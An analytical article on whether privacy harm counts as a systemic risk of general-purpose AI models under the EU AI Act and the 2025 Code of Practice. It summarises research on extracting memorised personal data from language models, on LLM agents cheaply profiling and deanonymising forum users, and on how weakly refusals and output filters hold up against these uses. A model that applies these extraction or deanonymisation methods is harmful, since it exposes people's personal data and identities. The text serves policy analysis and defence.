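# Privacy harm as a systemic risk of general-purpose AI models in EU law

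## Where does EU law name privacy as a systemic risk of AI models?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It includes rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into products such as chatbots and coding assistants. Companies that develop the most capable of these models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are roughly risks large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. The Act mentions harm to privacy among these risks only in a few words of Recital 110. A recital is an introductory paragraph that helps readers interpret an EU law but creates no duty by itself. The binding definition of systemic risk does not contain the word "privacy", so what a company must do about privacy depends on how one reads the definition and the recital together.

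### Which models and companies the duties cover

The Act has separate rules for models and for systems. *Article 3*, on the European Commission's website, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. An AI system is what people use. A chatbot, with its website and settings, is a system, and the model is the trained network inside it that produces the answers. A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free. The same model can be used in a recruitment tool, a medical assistant and a general chatbot, and its provider may never see what those products do with personal data.

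The rules on systemic risk cover only some of these models. Under *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard therefore rises as the best models improve. Because capability is hard to measure directly, the legislators added a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetical steps of a computer. According to *Recital 111*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy, this figure is an approximation that needs adjusting over time. The count covers operations used in the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

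A provider whose model meets the test must notify the European Commission, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists the criteria, including the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. None of the criteria measures what a model does with personal data. A model comes under the regime because it is powerful or widely used, and privacy becomes relevant only afterwards, when the provider must identify the resulting risks.

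*Article 55* requires providers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, along with the sources of those risks. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The duty to assess covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, so it applies to a provider's choice of training data even before anyone uses the model. Providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Every signatory of the safety chapter of the 2025 Code must assess a fixed list of four risks, which does not include privacy.

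The reporting duty is linked to privacy through the definition of a serious incident. Under Article 3(49), a malfunction qualifies if it leads to a breach of EU obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights", which include data-protection law. However, the definition concerns incidents involving AI systems, while Article 55 binds providers of models, so it is not obvious how far the definition applies to them.

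### The definition in Article 3(65)

All of these duties depend on what counts as a systemic risk. A privacy harm counts only if it satisfies every part of the definition in Article 3(65).

A systemic risk must first be a risk, which Article 3(2) of the AI Act defines as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. A rare disclosure that does severe harm can therefore qualify as a risk, and so can a milder harm that happens often.

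A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. This is the hardest condition for privacy harm to meet, because weaker models can also reveal personal data. Most of the dispute over privacy's place in the regime is about how strictly to read this condition.

A systemic risk must have a significant impact on the Union market. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to fundamental rights, people's health and safety, public security or society at large. Because foreseeable harm is enough, a provider cannot wait for damage to happen before assessing the risk.

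Finally, the risk must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's provider through the companies that build on it to their users. If a model has stored a patient's medical history from its training data, every product built on that model has the same problem. But if a shop misconfigures its chatbot and it leaks the shop's own customer list, the harm doesn't spread to other products built on the model.

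The definition covers privacy through the words "fundamental rights". In EU law these are mainly the rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal status as the EU treaties. Article 7 of the Charter protects private and family life, the home and communications. Article 8 protects personal data. Anyone who uses such data must do so fairly, for specified purposes and on a legitimate basis, and people have a right to see and correct what others hold about them. The two rights overlap, but some personal data, such as a name and job title on a company's website, is hardly private. A model that deduces someone's sexual orientation from their holiday posts affects both rights. The definition therefore covers more than the recital, which uses only the word "privacy".

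### Half a phrase in Recital 110

*Recital 110* mentions privacy in the seventh of eight items on its list of what "international approaches have so far identified": "facilitation of disinformation or harming privacy with threats to democratic values and human rights". The recital opens with a more general list of systemic risks, which doesn't mention privacy but is left open by the words "include, but are not limited to". That list covers major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, damage to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. Between the two lists, the recital gives factors that influence the risks, such as a model's capability, its reach and its access to tools.

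The words about democratic values and human rights can be read as a condition that a privacy harm must meet, or as a description of what is at stake whenever a model harms privacy. If they are a condition, a model that lets a government unmask thousands of anonymous critics would count, but a model that occasionally gives out a stranger's phone number would not. However, privacy is itself a human right, so any privacy harm seems to meet the condition automatically, unless "threats to human rights" means a danger to the rights of a great many people. Christoph Winter, general editor of a scholarly commentary on this part of the Act, said in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026) that many of its most consequential provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

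The phrase has a likely source, and the source helps with the choice. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies in whose meetings the EU takes part, issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It is voluntary guidance, and its first action is a call to test for seven groups of risks. The resemblance to Recital 110 is close:

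| Subject | G7 code | Recital 110 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "weapons development, design acquisition, or use" | The same words |
| Cyberattack | "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | The same words |
| Bias and breaches of law | Harmful bias and discrimination, or violation of legal frameworks, "including on privacy and data protection" | Harmful bias and discrimination "with risks to individuals, communities or societies" |
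| Disinformation and privacy | "Threats to democratic values and human rights", with two examples: "the facilitation of disinformation or harming privacy" | "the facilitation of disinformation or harming privacy", then "with threats to democratic values and human rights" |

The recital repeats all seven items on the G7 list in the same order and omits the same comma after "design". The EU drafters added one item before these, on misuse and loss of control.

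The dates are also consistent with borrowing. The code was released on 30 October 2023, according to its entry in AGORA (2023), a database of AI laws and policies. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) describes how EU legislators added systemic risk to the Act late, after ChatGPT had disrupted a draft that the Commission wrote before such models were in wide public use. The final Act dates from 13 June 2024. It remains unclear exactly when the negotiators inserted the passage, so the case for borrowing rests on the sequence of events and on the wording, which alone makes the case strong.

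The G7 text gives harming privacy as an example of a threat to democratic values and human rights, so anyone applying it would not have to prove a further threat. This favours reading the recital's qualifier as a description of privacy harm rather than a separate requirement. It also suggests that the ambiguity arose by accident, when someone reordered the sentence and changed "including" to "with".

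However, a lawyer could argue from the G7 code that "harming privacy" originally meant something closer to surveillance than to leakage. Privacy appears twice in the code's list of risks, and the EU drafters dropped the item on breaches of privacy and data-protection law. They may not have regarded ordinary breaches as systemic, or they may have seen no need to repeat what EU law already forbids. The G7 list was also wider than systemic risk, since organisations commit to address "these risks, in particular systemic risks". The code addresses the leaking of sensitive data separately, under its eleventh action, which encourages privacy-preserving training methods and testing.

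These points are not enough to make the qualifier a condition. The choice matters less in practice than it seems, because Article 3(65) sets its own size requirement, which a single disclosed phone number does not meet however one reads the recital.

### What a recital can and cannot do

Even a clear recital would have limited force. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the final authority on interpreting EU law, has held for decades that a recital cannot override an article. *Deutsches Milch-Kontor GmbH v Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2005) concerned export refunds for cheese that the German customs office considered to be for processing. A recital described the refund rates as calculated for cheese "intended for direct consumption". The CJEU held that recitals have no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the actual provisions, so the exporter could still qualify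 for a refund if the cheese fitted one of the listed product codes.

The CJEU's *FT v DW* (2023) is closer to the present subject because it concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the use of personal data. A patient who suspected his dentist of mistakes wanted a free copy of his records, but the dentist wanted him to pay. One of the GDPR's recitals describes the right of access as a way for people to learn what others do with their data and to check that the use is lawful. But the patient wanted the records for a possible claim against the dentist. The court ruled that the recital could not narrow the right in the article, so the patient was entitled to his free copy. Later in the judgment, the court used the same recital to help establish what the right covers, including diagnoses and examination results in medical records.

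Both parts of that judgment apply to Recital 110. The recital cannot oblige a provider to assess a privacy risk that falls outside Article 3(65). It also cannot remove privacy from the "fundamental rights" that the article protects, even though its general list omits privacy and it includes a qualifier about democratic values. A court or the AI Office may cite the recital to show that the legislators had privacy in mind when they wrote about fundamental rights. The recital is much less helpful for interpreting the words "specific to", because it lists privacy without explaining how a privacy harm has to relate to a model's capabilities.

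### The GDPR alongside the Act

A privacy harm that is not a systemic risk can still be unlawful. Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, EU law on personal data, privacy and the confidentiality of communications continues to apply to personal data processed in connection with the Act. The Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from narrow exceptions such as the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The current wording of Article 2(7) comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

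The GDPR covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, and almost anything done with it, including collecting, storing, retrieving and disclosing it. It gives individuals rights to see, correct and sometimes erase their data. Article 55 of the AI Act requires the provider to assess in advance what the model might do across the whole Union, but gives individuals no such rights. A provider can therefore have duties under both laws for the same model, and meeting one set does not satisfy the other.

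The Omnibus left Articles 3(65), 51 and 55 unchanged. It added a ban, applicable since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system is not intended for this purpose, the ban on marketing it applies only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The legislators justified the ban partly by Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter, and described a technology that can "enable abuse at scale". They placed the ban among the Act's prohibited practices, which concern AI systems, rather than among the duties of model providers.

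## How can a general-purpose model harm privacy on a large scale?

A general-purpose model can harm privacy through memorisation, when it reproduces personal data stored during training, such as a patient's address from a leaked document. It can also do so through inference, when it infers facts about people from material that a user supplies or that it finds on the web. For example, it might infer from a woman's forum posts that she lives in Melbourne, a fact that may not have been in any dataset. Inference becomes mass inference when someone repeats it for thousands of people at little expense. The difference between memorisation and inference matters for prevention because a developer can delete an address from the training data but cannot delete the model's ability to draw conclusions from text.

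### Testing for memorisation

Language models write by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable if the model produces it exactly when given the text that preceded it in the training data. For example, if a training document contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model continues "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. In this test the model always picks the most likely next token, so a string is either extractable or not.

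Chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can give different answers. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes et al., 2024) therefore measures how likely the true text is to appear at least once in several attempts. If one attempt produces it with probability q, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q = 0.1%, that probability is about 63% for 1,000 attempts and about 95% for 3,000. A test that makes one attempt would almost certainly miss this text, but a service with millions of users might reveal it before long. The calculation assumes that every attempt starts from the right prompt. An attacker looking for a phone number they don't already know would also have to recognise it among hundreds of wrong ones.

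A match between a model's output and its training data does not always prove memorisation. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) explains that short matches can be coincidences or come from hints in the prompt. Researchers therefore usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. This standard works for books but works poorly for personal data, because an email address is much shorter than 50 tokens and a model can often guess one from a person's name and employer.

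### How much models memorise

Early experiments by Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation grows with scale. They tested the GPT-Neo models, which range from 125 million to 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on text from their training set, a public collection called the Pile. A tenfold increase in model size raised the extractable share of the test sequences by 19 percentage points. Text was also easier to extract when it appeared more often in the training data or when the prompt was longer. The researchers extracted 33% of the sequences from the largest model with 50 tokens of prompt and 65% with 450. The sample deliberately contained a lot of repeated text, so these percentages show the trend but don't measure how much of the whole training set a model stores. The researchers estimated that share to be at least 1% for the largest model.

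These were research models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, then extracted memorised training data, including personal details, from ChatGPT, which was already widely used by the public.

According to Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Gemma 3 models memorise long passages at much lower rates than earlier Gemma and Gemini models. The rates hardly differed between the versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Google also found no personal information in the memorised outputs, using a tool that tends to over-report it. However, Hayes and colleagues warn that company reports which test only the most likely continuation can underestimate how much memorised text users would see over many attempts.

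Recent models can still store very long texts. Cooper shows part of an experiment that extracted an entire Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that a test of four commercial models and fourteen books extracted near-verbatim text. But these results are weak evidence about personal data, because popular books probably appear many times in training data, while most people's private details do not.

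Two studies from early 2026 directly tested whether language models reproduce personal data, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) examined 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) from the Pile. Each model received up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. Pythia-6.9B reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and a model about one-fortieth of its size reproduced 2.7%. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar tests in 32 languages and argues that most such successes are guesses. The largest model tested reproduced about 1% of email addresses, mostly when the prompt already contained most of the characters, for example in the person's name. Many of the phone numbers it got right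 followed a nearly identical fax number. Excluding prompts with strong hints reduced the success rate almost to zero.

Subramani and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. The larger Pythia models reproduced almost 20% of email addresses but at most about 5% of phone numbers, which are harder to guess. The test did not control for hints, so 13.6% is probably too high as a measure of memorisation. It is still a fair measure of disclosure, since a correct guess also reveals someone's address. Both teams used older models because they needed to know exactly what was in the training data, and companies rarely publish this for current models. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) provides some newer evidence of leakage, based on asking Llama 3.2 for people's birthdays, email addresses and home addresses, and concludes that all three are particularly prone to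 leak.

The privacy risk from memorisation therefore grows with the number of users, because more users make more attempts to extract memorised data. The link between memorisation and capability is less certain. Larger models usually memorise more than smaller ones trained in the same way, although *Shared Path* (2025) found an exception in the mT5 family, and the Gemma results suggest that a better training method can outweigh the effect of size.

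### What reduces memorisation, and what it costs

The simplest measure is deduplication, which means removing repeated text before training. It has little effect on quality, since repeated text is often poor, and Carlini and colleagues found that models rarely reproduce text that occurs only a few times. They can still do so, however, and unusual material carries its own risk. *TRAP* (2026) found that a model can memorise a very small category of data far more when it is mixed into a larger training set than when the model trains on it alone. The paper also warns developers not to treat good results on held-out text, the usual sign that training is going well, as evidence of privacy.

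Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee about how much any one record can affect a model. During training, the developer caps how much each record can change the model and adds random noise. Adding or removing one record can then change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for failure, so a smaller ε (epsilon) means a stronger guarantee. Google trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion parameters, with ε = 2, which makes the factor about 7.4. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), tests on about a million samples of training data detected no memorisation.

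However, the guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person. Some documents entered VaultGemma's training data as many as seven times, and each copy counts separately. For seven copies, the standard worst-case limit rises from e^2 (about 7.4) to e^14 (about 1.2 million), which is too high to guarantee meaningful protection. The guarantee therefore protects a secret well if it appears once, but may not protect a home address posted on many websites.

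The guarantee also makes the model much less useful. VaultGemma's developers say it performs about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. It scored 11% on a test of general knowledge, against 40% for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that differentially private models also make more false statements. They trained an older model further on new Wikipedia articles and then asked it to write articles on the same subjects. For articles about AI, an automated check rated 37.7% of its claims correct with ordinary training and 31.6% with differential privacy at ε = 8. The private model made up false claims instead of simply leaving out rare facts.

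A provider can also filter a model's answers to block exact copies of training text. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) showed in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that this misses text with small changes. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* found that near-copies were about 24 times as common as exact copies, which makes this a serious weakness. Filters also don't help once people can download a model and run it themselves. Training a chatbot not to recite its training data has similar limits. Cooper describes an experiment in which ChatGPT reproduced passages from New York Times articles after researchers retrained it through its public interface.

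### Inferring what people did not say

None of these measures prevents inference, because the personal material reaches the model after training, in a prompt or a search result. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran the first large test. They read the comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and labelled attributes such as each person's age, location, income and relationship status. They then gave the comments to nine language models. GPT-4 did best, matching 85.5% of the labels with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. In one example, a commenter complained about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 recognised a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. Staab and colleagues estimated that the models needed a hundredth of the cost and 1/240 of the time that human profilers would.

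These accuracy figures measure agreement with careful human readers, because Staab and colleagues had no independent record of who the Reddit users were. They also chose forums where people were likely to reveal personal details and dropped the labels they were least sure of. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du et al., 2025) criticises many profiling studies more broadly for using clean, selected material, while real posts are messy and often reveal nothing. The cost advantage is harder to dismiss, because a profiler who can read everyone's posts does not need most of them to reveal anything.

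Removing names and places from the posts helps only partly. After Staab and colleagues ran the comments through commercial anonymisation software, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%. It could still use local slang and other indirect clues. The models seldom refused requests, and Google's, which refused most often, did so only 10.7% of the time.

By 2026 researchers were testing agents, which are models that can search the web and choose their own next steps. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent only the names and employers of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Using GPT-4o, the agent found about 70 facts per person in five minutes, for under $3 per person, and 92% of the facts were correct. Human experts took 18 minutes and found 15 facts, all correct. Academics leave an unusually full public record, so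 this was close to a worst case. Without web search, four of the five models tested got no facts right and the fifth got about 7% right, so the profiles came from gathering and interpreting public material, not from memorised data.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025) warn in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* that models can also infer precise locations from photos that seem anonymous. Chen and colleagues' agent also read text in the background of pictures and looked for geographic clues, though their results do not show how much this helped to locate anyone.

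### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Inference does the most damage when it connects an anonymous account to a real person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names and links, and asked an agent to identify the person. It identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

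Researchers describe such results with two numbers. Recall is the share of identifiable people whom the attacker correctly names, here 67%. Precision is the share of the attacker's answers that are correct, here 90%. Suppose an attacker achieves 60% recall at 90% precision on 10,000 accounts, all belonging to identifiable people. The attacker correctly names 6,000 people. Those 6,000 are 90% of the names given, so the attacker gives about 6,667 names, of which about 667 are wrong. At $1 to $4 per account, the operation costs $10,000 to $40,000. A government using this method to find anonymous critics would unmask 6,000 of them and blame the wrong person about 667 times.

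Real forums also have users who cannot be matched with anyone. If the attacker adds 90,000 such accounts and wrongly names someone for 1% of them, that makes 900 more errors, and precision drops to about 79%. An attacker can avoid this by naming someone only when the evidence is strong, but will then find fewer people. In one of Lermen and colleagues' simulations, where only one account in 10,000 had a match, a cautious attack with 90% precision still found about 9% of the people who could be found.

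Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the Hacker News users were easy targets, because people who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide. The team also tried a more realistic case, using interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published with identifying details partly removed. The agent appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists correctly and 2 wrongly, but the researchers had to judge for themselves whether the matches were correct.

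The evidence that inference improves with capability is fairly strong. In Staab and colleagues' test, accuracy rose from 51% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 66% for the largest, with GPT-4 well above both. Lermen and colleagues separately tested matching 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At 99% precision, an older statistical method found 0.1% of the matches, while a system built on language models found 36%, or 45% when the final model spent more effort on reasoning. Lermen and colleagues point out that a skilled investigator could use the same clues, so the main change is the cost. This makes it harder to decide whether the law should treat the risk as specific to the most advanced models.

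Mass inference does not need many users, because one person with a modest budget can target thousands of others. More users also means more people who might misuse a model, but the harm depends more on how many people have left information about themselves that can be found. When Lermen and colleagues used the films that Reddit users discussed to link two sets of posts by the same person, they matched 3% of users with one film in common between the sets and 48% of those with ten or more.

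Refusals offer some protection, but how much depends heavily on the product. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Google's own research agent refused every request to profile someone, but the same Gemini model refused only about 3% of the time inside an agent the researchers built. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably block such attacks, because each step looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. They suggest that websites limit bulk access to users' posts, which would slow attackers but would not protect posts someone has already copied.

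### Has memorisation had too much attention?

Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers have concentrated on memorisation while more serious threats have grown elsewhere. They classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 92% concerned either memorisation or cryptographic protection for users' conversations. Less than 8% concerned inference, leaks by agents or the gathering of scattered public facts. The 92% covers two different subjects, so it overstates the attention given to memorisation alone, but researchers have clearly neglected inference.

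*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) re-examined representative strings that earlier research had reported as memorised by a Pythia model. They were mostly predictable patterns, licence texts, code and extracts from books, and none contained sensitive personal data. Along with the findings of Luo and colleagues, this suggests that reported memorisation rates are a poor guide to privacy harm. Models can also infer personal information about almost anyone who writes in public, and the defences against inference are weaker than those against memorisation.

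Memorisation remains an unsolved problem. The low rates in recent models may partly result from that research, and they could rise again if developers stopped taking precautions. Even a low rate can affect many people when the training data is large enough. Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses, counting repeats, so a model that had memorised 0.1% of them would hold about 12,600.

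## What does the 2025 Code of Practice ask providers to do about privacy?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires its signatories to consider privacy, but each signatory decides whether harm to privacy is a systemic risk of its model. If so, it must test for the risk, set limits on it and make sure the risk is within those limits before releasing the model. Otherwise, it has to do little more than describe to the AI Office how it screened its risks.

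The Code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for those whose models come under the systemic-risk rules. Independent experts led the drafting, with Samwald, Bengio and colleagues responsible for the safety chapter, and took comments from companies, researchers and civil society. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that completes every step but misses a privacy risk that meets the definition in Article 3(65) could therefore be in breach of Article 55.

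### Privacy in the drafts

The final Code followed three drafts, dated 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). None of the drafts included privacy in its main list of risks.

The first draft listed six risks that signatories would have to treat as systemic: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. Signatories "may identify" others, and the examples included "large-scale privacy infringements and surveillance". The drafters also asked readers which risks to add to the list.

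In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories "commit to considering" additional risks, including "privacy infringements and surveillance", which is firmer wording than the first draft's "may". The drafters said that in choosing their main list of risks, they had considered whether major international frameworks recognise a risk, whether model providers can assess it, and whether anyone has shown how to do so. Privacy seems to meet all three criteria. The G7's Hiroshima code, which the drafters gave as an example of such a framework, includes it, and by 2023 researchers had tested commercial models for both memorisation and inference. The drafters did not explain why they left privacy off the main list.

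The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut that list to four risks by removing discrimination and merging automated AI research into loss of control, a step the second draft had already begun. Privacy moved to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration". A signatory had to select one of these only if the risk was specific to its model's high-impact capabilities and it could reasonably foresee that the model would pose the risk. The drafters argued that the GDPR and other laws deal better with some of the risks they had left out. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the main list omitted privacy even though Recital 110 names it.

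The final Code kept the four risks but changed how it treats other risks. Its Appendix 1.1, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, starts with five broad types of risk, namely risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then gives examples, including "privacy and the protection of personal data", that signatories "will draw upon" when they list a model's possible risks. The drafters removed the words "for potential consideration". They also added "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the third draft's list of things that can give rise to a systemic risk. The final text is therefore more demanding than the third draft about how a provider looks for privacy risks, although privacy is still not one of the four.

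Between the second and third drafts, the wording also changed from "privacy infringements and surveillance" to "privacy and the protection of personal data", which matches the rights in Articles 7 and 8 of the Charter. Under the final wording, a provider cannot dismiss a leak of work email addresses by arguing that the addresses were not private, though it can still dismiss the leak as too small to be systemic.

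### Screening a privacy risk

Measure 2.1 of the Code sets out how a provider identifies systemic risks. The provider must fully assess the four specified risks, whatever it thinks of them. It must first screen any other risk in three steps to decide whether that risk is systemic. For example, it would have to screen the risk that someone could use its new model to unmask anonymous critics.

The provider starts by compiling a list of risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic". It must draw on the examples in Appendix 1.1, which include privacy, so it cannot overlook privacy. It is less clear that every provider must list privacy, since a provider might consider the example and conclude that its model could not cause harm on that scale. The provider must also take account of outside research, incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information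 from the AI Office. A literature review would turn up the experiments by Lermen and colleagues, and a provider that had seen them would struggle to justify leaving deanonymisation off the list.

The provider then analyses the nature of each risk on the list. Appendix 1.2 has three "essential characteristics", which repeat the conditions in Article 3(65). There are also six "contributing characteristics", which the evidence on memorisation and mass inference supports to different degrees:

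| Contributing characteristic | Memorised personal data | Mass inference |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with the model's capabilities | Uncertain, since better training can outweigh size | Yes, better models identify more people |
| Grows with the model's reach | Yes, more users make more attempts | Only partly, since one user is enough |
| Happens fast | Usually not, unless someone extracts data in bulk | Yes, an attacker can run many searches at once |
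| Triggers other systemic risks or chain reactions | Possibly, if criminals use the data for fraud | Possibly, if someone uses the profiles for manipulation |
| Hard or impossible to reverse | Yes, nobody can recall a secret or a downloaded model | Yes, an unmasked critic cannot become anonymous again |
| A few people can do great harm | Possibly, if someone extracts data in bulk | Yes, one person can target thousands |

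Mass inference fits the six contributing characteristics better than memorisation does. But the appendix has no formula for weighing them, and fitting them well cannot make up for lacking an essential characteristic.

The drafters also treated a risk that "increases with model capabilities" as having only a contributing characteristic, and a risk "specific to high-impact capabilities" as having an essential one. A provider could accept that better models unmask more people and still argue that the risk is not specific to the best models, because GPT-4o could already profile people accurately and cheaply. The chairs of the drafting groups seem to favour a strict reading. In a statement published with the chapter, they urged the Commission to clarify that the duties cover only risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

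Other parts of the chapter support taking privacy seriously. Under its precautionary principle, providers identifying risks should consider current trends in adoption and development, particularly where the science is incomplete. A provider should therefore consider both what people do with its model today and what the model will make possible as agents become cheaper and more common. Samwald and colleagues also state that anyone in doubt about the appendix should interpret it in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm. Unmasking dissidents could cause very severe harm even if few people try it.

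As part of the same analysis, the provider looks at the sources of the risk. Appendix 1.3 lists many that bear on inference, such as access to tools, the ability to process large volumes of data, and how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards. Because profiling depends heavily on web search, a provider that tested only the bare model would badly underestimate the risk. Under the chapter, however, signatories recognise that they should consider the software into which others may foreseeably integrate the model. The list of sources is not exhaustive and omits memorisation and personal data in the training set, so a provider that used it as a checklist could easily miss both.

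Finally, the provider itself decides which risks on its list are systemic. It has a reason to leave privacy out, because each risk it identifies as systemic creates a lot of further work and might delay the model's release.

### If the provider identifies privacy as a systemic risk

The provider must write scenarios describing how the harm might happen, for example one in which a security service feeds an agent the posts of 10,000 anonymous accounts. It must then evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a number or a rating such as "moderate".

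Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards against the risk in question, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. This access would let privacy researchers measure what a model can infer about people when it doesn't refuse. A provider that never identified privacy as a risk does not have to provide it for privacy research.

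The provider must also decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, normally by defining measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one the model has not yet reached. For deanonymisation, a provider might set a tier at the point where a model names half of all identifiable people with 90% precision. Lermen and colleagues' agent already did better than that on its easy set of forum users, so the provider would need a higher tier or a harder test. Capability tiers make less sense for memorisation, because leakage depends heavily on the training data and method. The Code lets providers use other criteria for risks outside the specified four, so a provider could set a maximum rate at which its model reproduces personal data over many attempts.

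If the risk is unacceptable with a safety margin included, the provider must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then assess the risk again. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests, and releasing it in stages. Filtering the training data would help against memorisation. The options against mass inference are much weaker, and the Code expects safeguards to withstand attempts to get round them. A provider that rated the risk of mass inference as unacceptable might therefore be unable to reduce it without removing features that its customers want.

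The provider reports all of this to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report, normally by the time it places the model on the market. It must usually update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

### If it does not

A provider that screens privacy out does not have to write scenarios, run tests or set limits for privacy under the Code. However, it must still describe in its Model Report how it looked for risks of the types in Appendix 1.1, which include risks to fundamental rights. It must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment so that it can show them to the AI Office on request. The AI Office can therefore check how seriously the provider considered privacy.

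Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports and of their Frameworks (the documents that set out a company's general approach to systemic risk) only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A published Model Report summary has to describe the results of the assessment and the safeguards in broad terms, but the company does not have to explain why it left a risk out. The public therefore usually cannot tell whether a company that left out privacy analysed it carefully and rejected it or never gave it much thought.

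A decision to leave privacy out is also not final. The provider may have to update its report and repeat the assessment because of new incidents, new capabilities or better research, although it can reuse any parts that are still appropriate. A provider that rejected deanonymisation as a risk in 2025 would find it harder to reject it again after the experiments of 2026.

### Privacy under other headings

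The mandatory assessment covers some privacy harms through the four specified risks. The definition of harmful manipulation includes "personalised targeting" of large populations or important decision-makers, and mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics such as religion or sexual orientation. To assess this risk properly, a provider has to find out how well its model can adapt a message to an individual, which depends partly on what the model can infer about that person. But the definition covers only attempts to distort what people believe or do, so it excludes the most worrying use of mass inference, which is a government identifying anonymous critics in order to arrest them. Cyber offence has a similar limit. An attack on a hospital may expose thousands of medical records, but the provider has to assess how much its model helps with the attack, regardless of what the attackers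 steal.

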